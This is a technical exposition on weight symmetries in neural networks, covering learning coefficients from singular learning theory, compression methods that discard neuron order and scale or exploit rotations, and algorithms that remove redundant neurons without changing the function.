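ReLU networks are not regular, because certain rescalings of the weights leave the function unchanged. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models and replaces the penalty (S/2)·log n with λ·log n, where λ, without a subscript, is the learning coefficient.

The coefficient λ describes how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Let ε be the largest allowed excess over the minimum loss. As ε approaches zero, the volume of weights within this tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible power of log(1/ε). A direction in which the loss grows with the square of the distance contributes a width of about √ε, which adds ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ.

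A regular model therefore has λ = S/2. If rescaling is the only degeneracy, λ is (S − H)/2, or 5 instead of 6.5 for the running example. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* also gives λ/n as the leading term of the error in Bayesian learning. This matches Deng and colleagues' bound for noisy regression, where the squared error of s²(S − H)/n becomes (S − H)/(2n) in the units of this theory.

At more degenerate settings, λ is even smaller. A linear network that uses the same weight w in each of D layers computes w^D·x. If the correct function is zero, the squared error is proportional to w^(2D), so w can be as large as about ε^(1/(2D)) while the error stays below ε. λ is therefore 1/(2D), which falls from 0.5 with one layer to 0.1 with five. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues likewise found that λ can decrease with depth in two-parameter networks with polynomial activations. They computed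 λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two variables, using the exponents that remain after a suitable change of variables.

### Two neurons for a one-neuron function

A network with one spare neuron shows how much the setting matters. Let

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. This network has six parameters and two scaling factors. If the correct function needs both neurons, λ is (6 − 2)/2 = 2. Suppose instead that the correct function is ReLU(x), which one neuron can compute. After we fix the scales, each neuron has two numbers left, the slope it adds and the position of its fold.

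Suppose both neurons have their fold at zero and each adds half the slope. The total slope and the average fold position each have to be accurate to about √ε. The gap g between the folds can be as large as about ε^(1/3). With folds at −g/2 and g/2, the function is wrong only between them, by at most g/4, and the mean squared error is g³/96. How the neurons divide the slope doesn't matter. The exponents add up to λ = ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 4/3.

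The second neuron could also be unused. If its fold lies among the inputs, its slope must be close to zero, but the fold can be anywhere among them, so λ = 3/2. If the neuron is inactive on all inputs, its slope and fold are both free, and only the first neuron's slope and fold contribute. The table shows the penalty λ·log n for 10,000 examples.

| Situation | λ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular model with six parameters | 3 | 27.6 |
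| Both neurons needed | 2 | 18.4 |
| Second neuron has zero slope and a fold among the inputs | 3/2 | 13.8 |
| Both neurons share one fold | 4/3 | 12.3 |
| Second neuron never active | 1 | 9.2 |

The last row has the same coefficient as a network with one neuron, which has three parameters and one scaling factor. With enough data, the settings with the smallest λ dominate the evidence, so the spare neuron adds nothing to the term that grows with n. It adds only a constant penalty, which depends on how much of the prior makes the neuron inactive. The quotient by permutation and rescaling has four dimensions in every case except the regular model, so its dimension can't account for these differences.

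### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

For large networks, λ can be computed exactly only in special cases. One is a deep linear network, a chain of matrices without activations, for which Miki Aoyagi found formulas. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 parameters, so S/2 is 10,000, but λ is 5,000 if the correct product has full rank and 3,750 if it is zero.

In other networks, one estimates the local learning coefficient, which describes the surroundings of a single setting w*. The estimator draws weights w near w* with a probability proportional to

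exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss per example, β controls how strongly the loss counts and γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss over L(w*). Without the γ term, each direction with quadratic loss adds exactly ½, whatever its curvature.

With the γ term, a direction of curvature h adds ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate. This is half of MacKay's fraction, with γ as the prior precision, so the estimate also depends on the scale of the weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these values, the loss (aw − 1)² gives an estimate of about 0.14 at a = w = 1 and about 0.48 at a = 10 and w = 0.1, although the true coefficient is 0.5 at both points.

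Tests against known answers give mixed results. *From Global to Local* tested samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and those with adaptive step sizes were the most accurate. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared a standard sampler's estimates with their own exact values for two-parameter networks. The estimates were too low by 9.7% at depth 1 and 75.2% at depth 5.

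*Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists further limitations. Neural networks don't meet all the conditions under which such samplers provably converge. The estimate also depends on β, and the only theoretically justified value, 1/log n, was too small to give stable results. For the largest model in the study, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU, even with chains of only 100 steps.

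The study covered the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so S/2 ranges from 7 million to 3.45 billion. The estimates can't get close to these values because, with nβ = 30, an estimate of 7 million would require the loss to rise by more than 230,000 per token. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8, so an estimate above about 325 would require the sampled networks to do worse than guessing. The gap between the estimates and S/2 therefore reflects the chosen settings at least as much as any redundancy in the models. The estimates are more useful for comparing versions of the same model.

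### The link to compressibility

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes such comparisons. In theory, a message that conveys n examples by first sending a suitable network is longer than the unavoidable minimum by about λ·log n. A smaller λ also means that more of the nearby weight settings are good enough, so each weight can be stored less precisely. The paper derives that the number of bits per weight should grow in proportion to λ.

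To test this, the researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models at different stages of training to a limited number of values and recorded how many values were needed to keep the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training stages, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The theory instead predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, rises linearly with the coefficient. The two relationships can be hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

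Both quantities also increase during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives a similar curve. The close fit could therefore partly reflect that shared trend. Other ways of compressing the models gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave such uneven results that the researchers did not compare them with the coefficient.

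## Storing a network without its redundant information

A file of weights records the order and scale of the hidden neurons, although neither affects the function the network computes. Leaving this information out shortens the file by an amount we can calculate.

### What the order and the scales are worth

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, so specifying one takes log₂ n! bits, or about n·log₂ n − 1.44n. If the layer below has the same width, the layer has about n² weights. With n = 1,000 and 32 bits per weight, the weights take 32 million bits and the order accounts for 8,529 of them, or 0.027%.

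Reordering saves at most log₂ G bits, and it saves the full amount when every ordering is equally likely and no two neurons are identical. The orderings are normally equally likely because training from random initial weights treats all neurons in a layer the same way.

VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014, shows the size of the saving in a large network. It has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the last of which produces 1,000 outputs. Martinez, Shewakramani and colleagues (2020) note in *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune* that the layers of such a network form a simple chain, so each hidden layer can have its own permutation.

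| Hidden layers | Width | Bits for the order of one layer | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional | 64 | 296 | 592 |
| 2 convolutional | 128 | 716 | 1,432 |
| 3 convolutional | 256 | 1,684 | 5,052 |
| 6 convolutional | 512 | 3,875 | 23,251 |
| 2 fully connected | 4,096 | 43,250 | 86,500 |
| All 15 | 12,416 in total | – | about 116,800 |

The network has S = 138,357,544 parameters, which take 553 MB at 32 bits each. The order of all its neurons and channels accounts for about 15 kB of that. The network has H = 12,416 scalable units, so fixing their scales removes 0.009% of the parameters.

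Rounding makes it harder to fix the scales exactly on a computer. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. Multiplying it by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the result is exact unless the exponent leaves its range. Any other factor changes the digits, and the computer usually has to round them. In the running example, tripling the first neuron's incoming weights requires an outgoing weight of 2/3, which has no exact binary form. Using only powers of two, one can standardize the exponent of one weight per unit but not its digits, which saves at most 8 bits instead of 31.

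The table compares VGG-16 with a network that has one input, 128 hidden neurons and one output.

| | 1 input, 128 hidden neurons | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| File at 32 bits per parameter | 1,540 bytes | 553 MB |
| Order of the neurons | 90 bytes (5.8%) | 14.6 kB (0.0026%) |
| Scales, any factor, with rounding | 496 bytes (32%) | 48.1 kB (0.0087%) |
| Scales, powers of two only, at most | 128 bytes (8.3%) | 12.4 kB (0.0022%) |

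Storing each weight in fewer bits increases the share of storage taken up by the order of the neurons. But even at one bit per weight, that share would be less than 0.1% for VGG-16.

Reordering leaves every weight intact, but it can change the output slightly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, therefore tests networks after storage and calls a change strictly exact only if the outputs on a sample of inputs are identical.

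### Sorting the neurons and storing the gaps

Sorting the neurons doesn't shorten a file by itself. The saving comes from a code that relies on the list being sorted.

Suppose each bias in a layer of n neurons is one of M equally likely values. Storing it directly takes log₂ M bits. If the neurons are sorted by bias, one can instead store the gap between each bias and the previous one. The average gap is about M/n, and a good code for such gaps uses about log₂(M/n) + 1.44 bits. This saves about log₂ n − 1.44 bits per neuron, or almost exactly log₂ n! bits for the whole layer. In VGG-16's layers of 4,096 neurons, the saving is about 10.6 bits per neuron. The other weights take as much space as before.

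### A code for unlabelled graphs

Basu and Varshney (2018) took a different approach in *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a layer as a graph in which the inputs have labels but the neurons don't, and they assume that each weight has one of a few possible values. For a layer with N inputs and N neurons whose weights are 0 or 1, they proved that the shortest possible code has an average length of about

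N²·H(p) − log₂ N!

bits when N is large. Here p is the probability that a weight is 1, and H(p) is the entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for one weight. (This H is unrelated to the number of scalable units.) Each unlabelled graph corresponds to N! labelled ones, except in the rare case where some neurons are identical, so it is N! times as probable and needs log₂ N! fewer bits.

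Their code gets within two bits of the limit by counting neurons instead of listing them. Take four neurons with three incoming weights each, where 0 and 1 are equally likely: 101, 001, 110 and 011. Listing the weights takes 12 bits. The code proceeds as follows:

1. Record that there are four neurons, which the decoder often knows already.
2. Look at the first weight and record that two neurons have a 0 and two have a 1. This split has probability 6/16, so an efficient code spends log₂(16/6) ≈ 1.4 bits on it.
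3. Look at the second weight within each of these two groups. Both groups split into one and one, which has probability 1/2, so each split takes one bit.
4. Look at the third weight. Every group now contains a single neuron, so the four remaining weights take one bit each.

The total is 12 − log₂ 4! ≈ 7.4 bits. The decoder recovers the neurons in the order 001, 011, 101, 110. In a deeper network, the encoder rearranges the next layer's weights to match this order and then codes that layer the same way.

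Basu and Varshney tested the code on three small networks. One classifies film reviews and has 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and two outputs. They rounded its weights to 33 values, which lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 84.7%. The code then stored the 136,192 weights leading into the two hidden layers in 598,437 bits, or 4.4 bits per weight. Almost all of the reduction from 32 bits per weight comes from the rounding and from giving common values shorter codes. Recording the order of the neurons would take 1,012 bits, about 0.17% of the compressed size.

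The tests don't isolate this saving, because Basu and Varshney compared the measured lengths with a theoretical estimate instead of running the same coder on unsorted neurons. In a network that sorts news articles by topic, with weights limited to 33 values, the measured length differed from the estimate by 4,719 bits, while discarding the order saves only about 1,770 bits. A network can also run directly from its compressed form with little extra memory, but the film-review network then took 7.4 seconds instead of 0.17.

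### Bits-back coding

Bits-back coding achieves the same saving without a special code for sorted lists. It encodes another part of the message in the order of the neurons.

The order of two neurons can store one bit. Suppose the file so far ends in a 1. The encoder removes that bit and writes the two neurons in reverse sorted order. The decoder reads the neurons, detects that they are not sorted, and restores the 1. If the last bit had been 0, the encoder would have written them in sorted order.

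For a layer of n neurons, the encoder and decoder do the following:

1. The encoder sorts the neurons by a fixed rule.
2. It removes about log₂ n! bits from the end of the message it has already written, and reads them as a number that picks one of the n! orderings.
3. It puts the neurons in that order and writes their weights in the usual way.
4. The decoder reads the weights, sorts the neurons by the same rule, and works out which ordering the encoder had applied.
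5. It turns that ordering back into the removed bits, returns them to the end of the message, and continues with the earlier layers.

The file is log₂ n! bits shorter, although the weights still take their full length. The encoder has to store some other data first, because the method uses bits from that data at the start. The decoder must also recover the ordering exactly, which is easy for a permutation because sorting involves no rounding.

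### Why rotations save much more

Some networks have layers that can be rotated as well as reordered. A rotation of D numbers has D(D − 1)/2 independent angles, so the saving grows with D², as the number of weights does. For D = 4,096, eliminating the choice of rotation saves about 8.4 million numbers, or 16.8 MB at 16 bits each, compared with 5.4 kB for the order of 4,096 neurons.

Ordinary ReLU layers lack this rotation symmetry because ReLU treats each coordinate separately. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. A normalization that divides a whole vector by its length gives the same result whether we rotate before or after it, because rotation doesn't change the length. Transformers contain such normalizations, but their skip connections add each layer's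 input directly to its output, so we can't rotate each layer separately.

A pruning method called SliceGPT removes that obstacle. It deletes rows and columns from a transformer's weight matrices and adds a matrix to each skip connection that can absorb a rotation. In *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) used bits-back coding to store language models pruned with SliceGPT. Their method replaces the sorting rule with a standard direction. The encoder first rotates each layer so that WᵀW is diagonal, where W is a certain weight matrix. It then reads a random rotation from the message, applies it and stores the result. The decoder finds the rotation from the eigenvectors of WᵀW, using one extra bit per eigenvector to fix its sign, and returns the borrowed bits.

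The table shows some of the results. The slicing rate is the share of rows or columns that SliceGPT deleted, and both reductions are relative to the unpruned model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Slicing rate | Reduction from pruning | Reduction with bits-back | Perplexity before and after bits-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 20% | 9.5% | 13.8% | 16.59, 16.60 |
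| OPT-1.3B | 30% | 20.5% | 23.8% | 19.60, 19.66 |
| OPT-13B | 20% | 9.2% | 14.0% | 10.75, 10.77 |
| OPT-13B | 30% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 11.55, 11.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 6.86, 6.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | 21.5% | 25.1% | 8.63, 8.69 |

Across all 15 combinations of model and slicing rate, bits-back coding saved another 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, which is 4.1% to 5.3% of the pruned file. He et al. had estimated about 10%, and they attribute the difference mainly to the embedding and output layers, which don't have the symmetry. But those layers make up only a few percent of the largest models. He et al. also calculated their estimate as if all six weight matrices in a block were equally large, whereas in the OPT models two of them are four times as large as the others. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to between 5% and 6%, close to the measured saving.

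A computer can recover a rotation only approximately from rounded weights, so He and colleagues also store corrections for the weights with the largest errors. They describe the remaining changes in performance as inconsistent, and accuracy on their three question-answering tests went up about as often as down. But perplexity rose in 14 of the 15 cases, which suggests a small but real loss in performance.

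SliceGPT also creates much of the redundancy that bits-back coding removes. It adds two matrices to each block, which together hold about 2D² numbers, where D is the width after slicing. Bits-back coding uses the two rotations to save about D² numbers, roughly half of what SliceGPT added.

### Choosing a convenient member before rounding

All the methods so far store the weights without rounding them and omit which of the equivalent settings was chosen. One can also choose a setting that suits lossy compression, which saves space by changing the weights slightly, for example by rounding them. Equivalent settings compute the same function before rounding but not necessarily afterwards, so compression damages some much less than others.

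Choosing a suitable member of the equivalence class can save far more than log₂ G bits. That limit applies to the average saving relative to an ideal code for the weights, and practical formats are often far from ideal. The right choice can avoid the waste in a particular format, and the amount of waste need not be related to the number of orderings.

The simplest way to store weights as 8-bit integers uses one evenly spaced grid of 256 values for a whole layer. If one channel has weights between −128 and 128, the grid points are about 1 apart, so in another channel with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, every weight rounds to zero. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* by rescaling the channels before rounding.

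Their rule rescales each channel so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same range. If the ranges are r₁ and r₂, both become √(r₁r₂). For example, if one channel has ranges 256 and 1 and another has ranges 1 and 256, all four ranges become 16. The rule resembles the balancing of norms described earlier, but it uses the largest weights instead of the sum of squares because the largest weights determine the spacing of the grid.

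Nagel and colleagues tested the method on MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network for phones. The network uses ReLU6, which has a built-in scale, so they replaced it with ordinary ReLU.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Accuracy at 32 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| ReLU instead of ReLU6 | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| With equalized ranges | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| With large biases also moved to the next layer | 71.57% | 70.92% |
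| With average rounding errors also corrected | 71.57% | 71.19% |
| Original, with a separate grid for each channel | 71.72% | 70.65% |

Equalization raised the 8-bit network's accuracy from chance to within two points of the original, without any data or further training. The full method kept accuracy close to the original even at 6 bits, while the original network already lost much of its accuracy at 12 bits, a difference of at least six bits per weight.

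As the last row of the table shows, a separate grid for each channel solves the same problem without any rescaling, but it requires storing more grids and using hardware that supports them. Equalization therefore helped by making up for a weakness of the single grid. Its benefit also depends on how uneven the channels are beforehand. On ResNet-18, plain 8-bit rounding already gave 69.2%, and the full method raised this only to 69.7%, the same as at full precision.

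Martinez and colleagues applied permutations to vector quantization, which stores weights in blocks. A codebook lists a few hundred typical blocks, and the file replaces each block of weights with the number of the nearest entry. Suppose four neurons have outgoing weights 1, 5, 5 and 1 and the blocks have length two. The blocks (1, 5) and (5, 1) need two codebook entries. If we swap the last two neurons, both blocks become (1, 5) and need only one entry. The file doesn't need to record the swap.

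Thousands of neurons have too many possible orderings to try them all. Martinez and colleagues looked for one that spreads the blocks over as small a volume as possible, measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix. They started from a quick approximate solution, then tried 1,000 random swaps and kept those that helped. This took about ten minutes for ResNet-50. They then built the codebooks and trained the entries to recover accuracy.

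The full method compressed ResNet-50 from 97.5 MB to about 3 MB with an accuracy of 72.18%, about four points better than the best previous method at that size. The permutation contributed only a small part of this gain. When the components were added one at a time to ResNet-18, the permutation raised accuracy from 62.29% to 62.55%, while better codebooks and a better training method added another 0.76 points. In an object-detection network compressed from 169 MB to 6.65 MB, removing the permutation step lowered the detection score from 36.3 to 35.8.

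### Codecs from 2026

More recent work uses permutations to exploit similarities between layers. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (Lamaakal, 2026) treats the layers of a network like the frames of a video. Successive frames are usually similar, so a video file stores a few frames in full and only the changes for the rest. Successive layers look less alike, partly because their neurons are in unrelated orders, so the method matches each layer's hidden neurons and attention heads with the most similar ones in the layer before. A small predictor then estimates each layer from the previous one, and the file stores the rounded prediction errors.

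Lamaakal tested the codec on the language model Pythia-1.4B and the image classifier ViT-B/16. The table compares it with AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used methods for storing weights in four bits, and with a method that learns how to round and code the weights but doesn't align the layers.

| Method | Bits per weight (language model) | Perplexity | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-compensated codec | 4.2 | 15.95 | 80.92% |
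| AWQ | 4.2 | 16.25 | 80.25% |
| GPTQ | 4.3 | 16.40 | 80.10% |
| Motion-compensated codec | 2.8 | 16.40 | 80.15% |
| Learned rounding and coding | 2.9 | 17.30 | 78.70% |

The codec matches GPTQ's perplexity while using 2.8 bits per weight instead of 4.3. Lamaakal reports that the full gain requires alignment, prediction and the learned code, so exploiting the symmetry accounts for only part of it.

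The codec also stores permutations that its decoder uses to return every neuron to its original position. These take up 5.4% of the file in Lamaakal's breakdown. (The breakdown adds up to 300 MB, which is smaller than any of the codec's reported language-model files, so the percentage is only a rough guide.) Restoring the original order isn't needed to preserve the network's function. If neighbouring matrices use matching permutations, the decoder could leave the neurons in their aligned order and the file could omit the permutations.

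Koike-Akino kept the compressor fixed and searched for equivalent weights that would compress better. The compressor, Zstandard, is a general-purpose program that looks for repeated patterns in any kind of file. Rescaling can create such patterns. In one example, two hidden units have incoming weights (2, 4) and (4, 8) and outgoing weights (1/2, 1) and (1/4, 1/2). Dividing the incoming weights by 2 and 4, and multiplying the outgoing weights by the same factors, turns all four pairs into (1, 2). The eight numbers go from six distinct values to two, and their entropy falls from 2.5 bits per number to 1.

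Trained networks offer few such opportunities. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the search used permutations, power-of-two rescalings and changes of basis inside the attention layers. It reduced a 208.5 MB compressed file by 14,416 bytes, or 0.007%. The order of the hidden neurons alone accounts for about 53 kB of redundant information in this model, which has 30 feed-forward layers of 1,536 neurons each. Zstandard can't remove most of that because it can't exploit the fact that a list of neurons is sorted.

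When Koike-Akino allowed small changes to the function, the search saved about 3,000 times as many bytes as it did with the exact symmetries. Rounding off the last few binary digits of some weights and setting others to zero made the same compressed file 20.7% smaller and raised perplexity on a word-prediction test by 0.35%.

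## Removing whole neurons without changing the function

At some weight settings, called reducible, a narrower network computes exactly the same function. If every layer has 1,000 neurons, removing one neuron saves 2,001 parameters, while fixing its scale saves one. Storing a network more compactly, or forming the quotient by reordering and rescaling, leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

### When a neuron is unnecessary

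A neuron can be removed if its outgoing weights are all zero or its output is constant. Two neurons can be merged if their incoming weights and biases match, up to sign for tanh or up to a positive factor for ReLU.

Suppose we add a fourth neuron to the running example and divide the first neuron's contribution between the two.

| Neuron | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, −1) → 1 | (1, 2, −1) → 2 |
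| 2 | (3, −1, −1) → −1 | (3, −1, −1) → −1 |
| 3 | (−2, 1, 1) → 4 | (−2, 1, 1) → 4 |
| 4 | (2, 4, −2) → 0.5 | – |

Halving the fourth neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weight gives (1, 2, −1) → 1, a copy of the first neuron. We can therefore delete the fourth neuron and add its outgoing weight to the first neuron's, which becomes 2. At the input (2, 1), the two neurons contribute 3 + 3 = 6, and the merged neuron contributes 2·3 = 6.

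The merge reduces the network from 17 parameters to 13. Fixing the scales of the four-neuron network would also leave 13, but the merged network still has three scales to fix, which leaves 10. The functional dimension was already 10 before the merge, because the fourth neuron's columns in the Jacobian are multiples of the first neuron's.

ReLU neurons can also be redundant as a group when no two of them can merge. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the four neurons in

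ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

compute 2x + 1, which needs only the two neurons in ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(−2x − 1). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, include such linear groups in their catalogue of redundancies.

They also give an exact test for whether these changes can turn one ReLU network with one hidden layer into another, even one of a different width. ReLU(t) equals |t|/2 + t/2, and only the |t|/2 part has a fold. For each fold, the test multiplies the outgoing weight of each neuron with that fold by the length of the neuron's vector of incoming weights and bias, then adds the results. The changes can turn one network into the other exactly when these totals agree at every fold and the linear parts add up to the same function. In the example, neurons 1 and 4 have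 the same fold, and their total is √6 + 0.5·2√6 = 2√6, which matches the merged neuron's total.

### How one spare neuron connects the minima

A spare neuron adds dimensions to the set of equivalent settings. Rescaling alone moves the four-neuron network's weights over a four-dimensional surface. If neuron 1's outgoing weight returns to its full value of 2 and neuron 4's becomes zero, neuron 4's incoming weights and bias can take any values. These three free parameters and the scales of the other three neurons give a six-dimensional set of settings with the same function. Taking the quotient by rescaling removes four of those dimensions, so a two-dimensional set of points in the quotient still represents the same function.

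Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out how this affects the minima of the training loss. They considered smooth activations, which have no rescaling symmetry. Suppose a network needs at least r hidden neurons to fit the data perfectly, and only one solution with r neurons exists, apart from reordering. The loss at this width then has r! isolated minima.

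A wider network can compute the same function as a narrower one by duplicating neurons and splitting each original neuron's outgoing weights among its copies. It can also include extra neurons whose outgoing weights are zero or cancel out. Each arrangement gives a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set of minima.

If three neurons are enough, a three-neuron network has 3! = 6 isolated minima, while a four-neuron network has 60 flat sets of minima. In 24 of these sets, one neuron has zero outgoing weights and arbitrary incoming weights. In the other 36, two neurons have the same incoming weights. Each set of the first kind intersects three of the second kind, and each set of the second kind intersects two of the first, so one can move between any two minima without raising the loss, using the same sliding-puzzle moves as in redundant tanh networks. In a deeper network, one extra neuron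 in every hidden layer is enough to connect all the minima.

Extra neurons also multiply the stationary points, where the gradient is zero and training can stall even if the loss is still high. A stationary point of a network too narrow to fit the data becomes many flat sets of stationary points in a wider one. Suppose the data require 30 neurons and the network has 31. By the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues, each stationary point of a 29-neuron network produces about 6.6 times as many flat sets as there are flat sets of minima. If the network has 300 neurons instead, the sets of minima outnumber all the others by a factor of more than 25,000, provided the narrower networks do not have too many stationary points.

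These are counts of sets, all of which have zero volume, and they don't measure the chance of reaching one. Experiments still agree with the trend. On data from a network with four hidden neurons, networks with five hidden neurons reached a perfect fit from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 did so consistently.

In the opposite direction, *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves that one can remove redundant neurons one at a time, preserving the function on all inputs that can occur, until no redundant neurons are left. If the original network's parameters were a stationary point, the smaller network's parameters are too.

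Training can reach reducible weight settings. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons each on data from a four-neuron network, using a specially chosen smooth activation. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 neurons either copied one of the original four or belonged to a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. Four neurons per network were enough, so 300 of the 500 could be removed. This was a favourable case, because a small network had generated the data and training continued until almost no error remained.

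### Exact removal from trained ReLU networks

Image classifiers have no known small network behind their data, so one has to search for redundant neurons. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm called LEO that does this for ReLU networks. It preserves the function on a bounded set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Starting with the first hidden layer, it proceeds as follows:

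1. Find out whether each neuron's sum can be positive, and whether it can be negative, for any allowed input.
2. If the sum is always negative, delete the neuron.
3. If the incoming weights are all zero, add the neuron's constant contribution to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron.
4. If the sum is always positive, the neuron is linear. If its incoming weights are also a weighted sum of those of other always-active neurons, delete it and adjust their outgoing weights and the next layer's biases.
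5. If all the remaining neurons in a layer are always active, delete the layer and connect its neighbours directly.

Step 1 is the difficult part. In the first layer, setting each pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight gives the largest possible sum. In later layers, the sum also depends on which earlier neurons are active. LEO therefore gives every ReLU a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which searches the combinations systematically.

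The researchers tested LEO on networks with two hidden layers, trained on the MNIST digits. Some training runs used an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Each row of the table is an average over 31 networks.

| Neurons per layer | ℓ₁ penalty | Accuracy | Hidden neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 96.68% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 8.3% |
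| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 22% |
| 50 | None | 97.62% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 15.1% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 29.4% |
| 100 | None | 98.00% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, LEO could not remove a neuron from any of the 93 networks. A mild penalty improved accuracy and made some neurons removable. A stronger one made more neurons removable but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. LEO itself does not change accuracy, since the smaller network gives the same outputs.

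None of the deleted neurons ever became active. The penalty had made many neurons' weights orders of magnitude smaller than their biases. For example, a neuron with a bias of −0.5 whose positive weights add up to 0.3 cannot become active on pixels between 0 and 1. If the bias is positive instead, the neuron is always active. In the widest networks with the stronger penalty, about 93 of the 200 hidden neurons were always active, but LEO could not merge any of them because their incoming weights were linearly independent.

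The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 89,610 parameters in total. Fixing the scales removes 200 of them, or 0.2%. Deleting neurons removes about 20% with the mild penalty, 38% with the stronger one, and none without a penalty.

LEO took about seven minutes on each of these networks. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) made the search faster by looking for neurons that switch between active and inactive. Two inputs are enough to rule a neuron out, one that activates it and one that doesn't. The algorithm first runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron that switches. A solver then looks for inputs that put as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. When no input can do this for any of them, the remaining neurons are proved to be always active or always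 inactive.

On CIFAR-10, this was 183 times as fast as the earlier method in the median case. It handled networks with two hidden layers of 800 neurons or five of 100, although some runs exceeded the three-hour limit. In large enough MNIST networks trained with an ℓ₁ penalty that did not reduce accuracy, it removed around 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. On CIFAR-10, it removed up to 56% of the connections. Without the penalty, the savings were again negligible.

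The size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it could be removed without changing the function. Magnitude pruning, a common approximate method, deletes the smallest weights first. When it deleted as many connections as the exact method, it kept 18% of those that the exact method had shown to be useless. It would have kept some of these connections until it had removed 99% of all weights.

### Networks that are only nearly reducible

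The exact test is strict because it covers every combination of pixel values, and most combinations look nothing like a photograph or a digit. Serra and colleagues also tried a shortcut that checks only the training images. On average, 32% of the neurons in their MNIST classifiers never switched between active and inactive on those images, compared with about 41% for CIFAR-10 and 42% for CIFAR-100. Only about 1% of these neurons switched on the test images. Far more neurons are therefore redundant on realistic data than on all possible inputs, at least in these networks, many of which were trained with an ℓ₁ penalty.

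Very small networks may have no removable neurons. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) examined three networks with 12, 16 and 24 hidden neurons, each trained to distinguish two digits. Every neuron was active on at least one validation image, even after the researchers deleted the smallest 95% of the weights. This rules out neurons that never activate, but some neurons could still be duplicates of others.

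Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied near-duplicates in tanh networks with one hidden layer. Exact redundancy is easy to detect in these networks. Sorting the h neurons first makes it possible to remove the four kinds of redundancy described earlier in on the order of h·log h steps, which gives the smallest possible network. The number of neurons in that network is the rank of the weight setting, which is different from the rank of the Jacobian.

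The proximate rank is the smallest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε. A simple algorithm finds an upper bound on it by grouping the neurons in order. Each neuron joins an existing group if its incoming weights and bias are within ε of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the neurons. For example, three neurons might have incoming weights 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, equal biases and outgoing weights of 1, with ε = 0.1. If the algorithm starts from 1.00, it puts 1.08 in the same group but not 1.16, so it finds two groups. Moving all three weights to 1.08 would leave one group.

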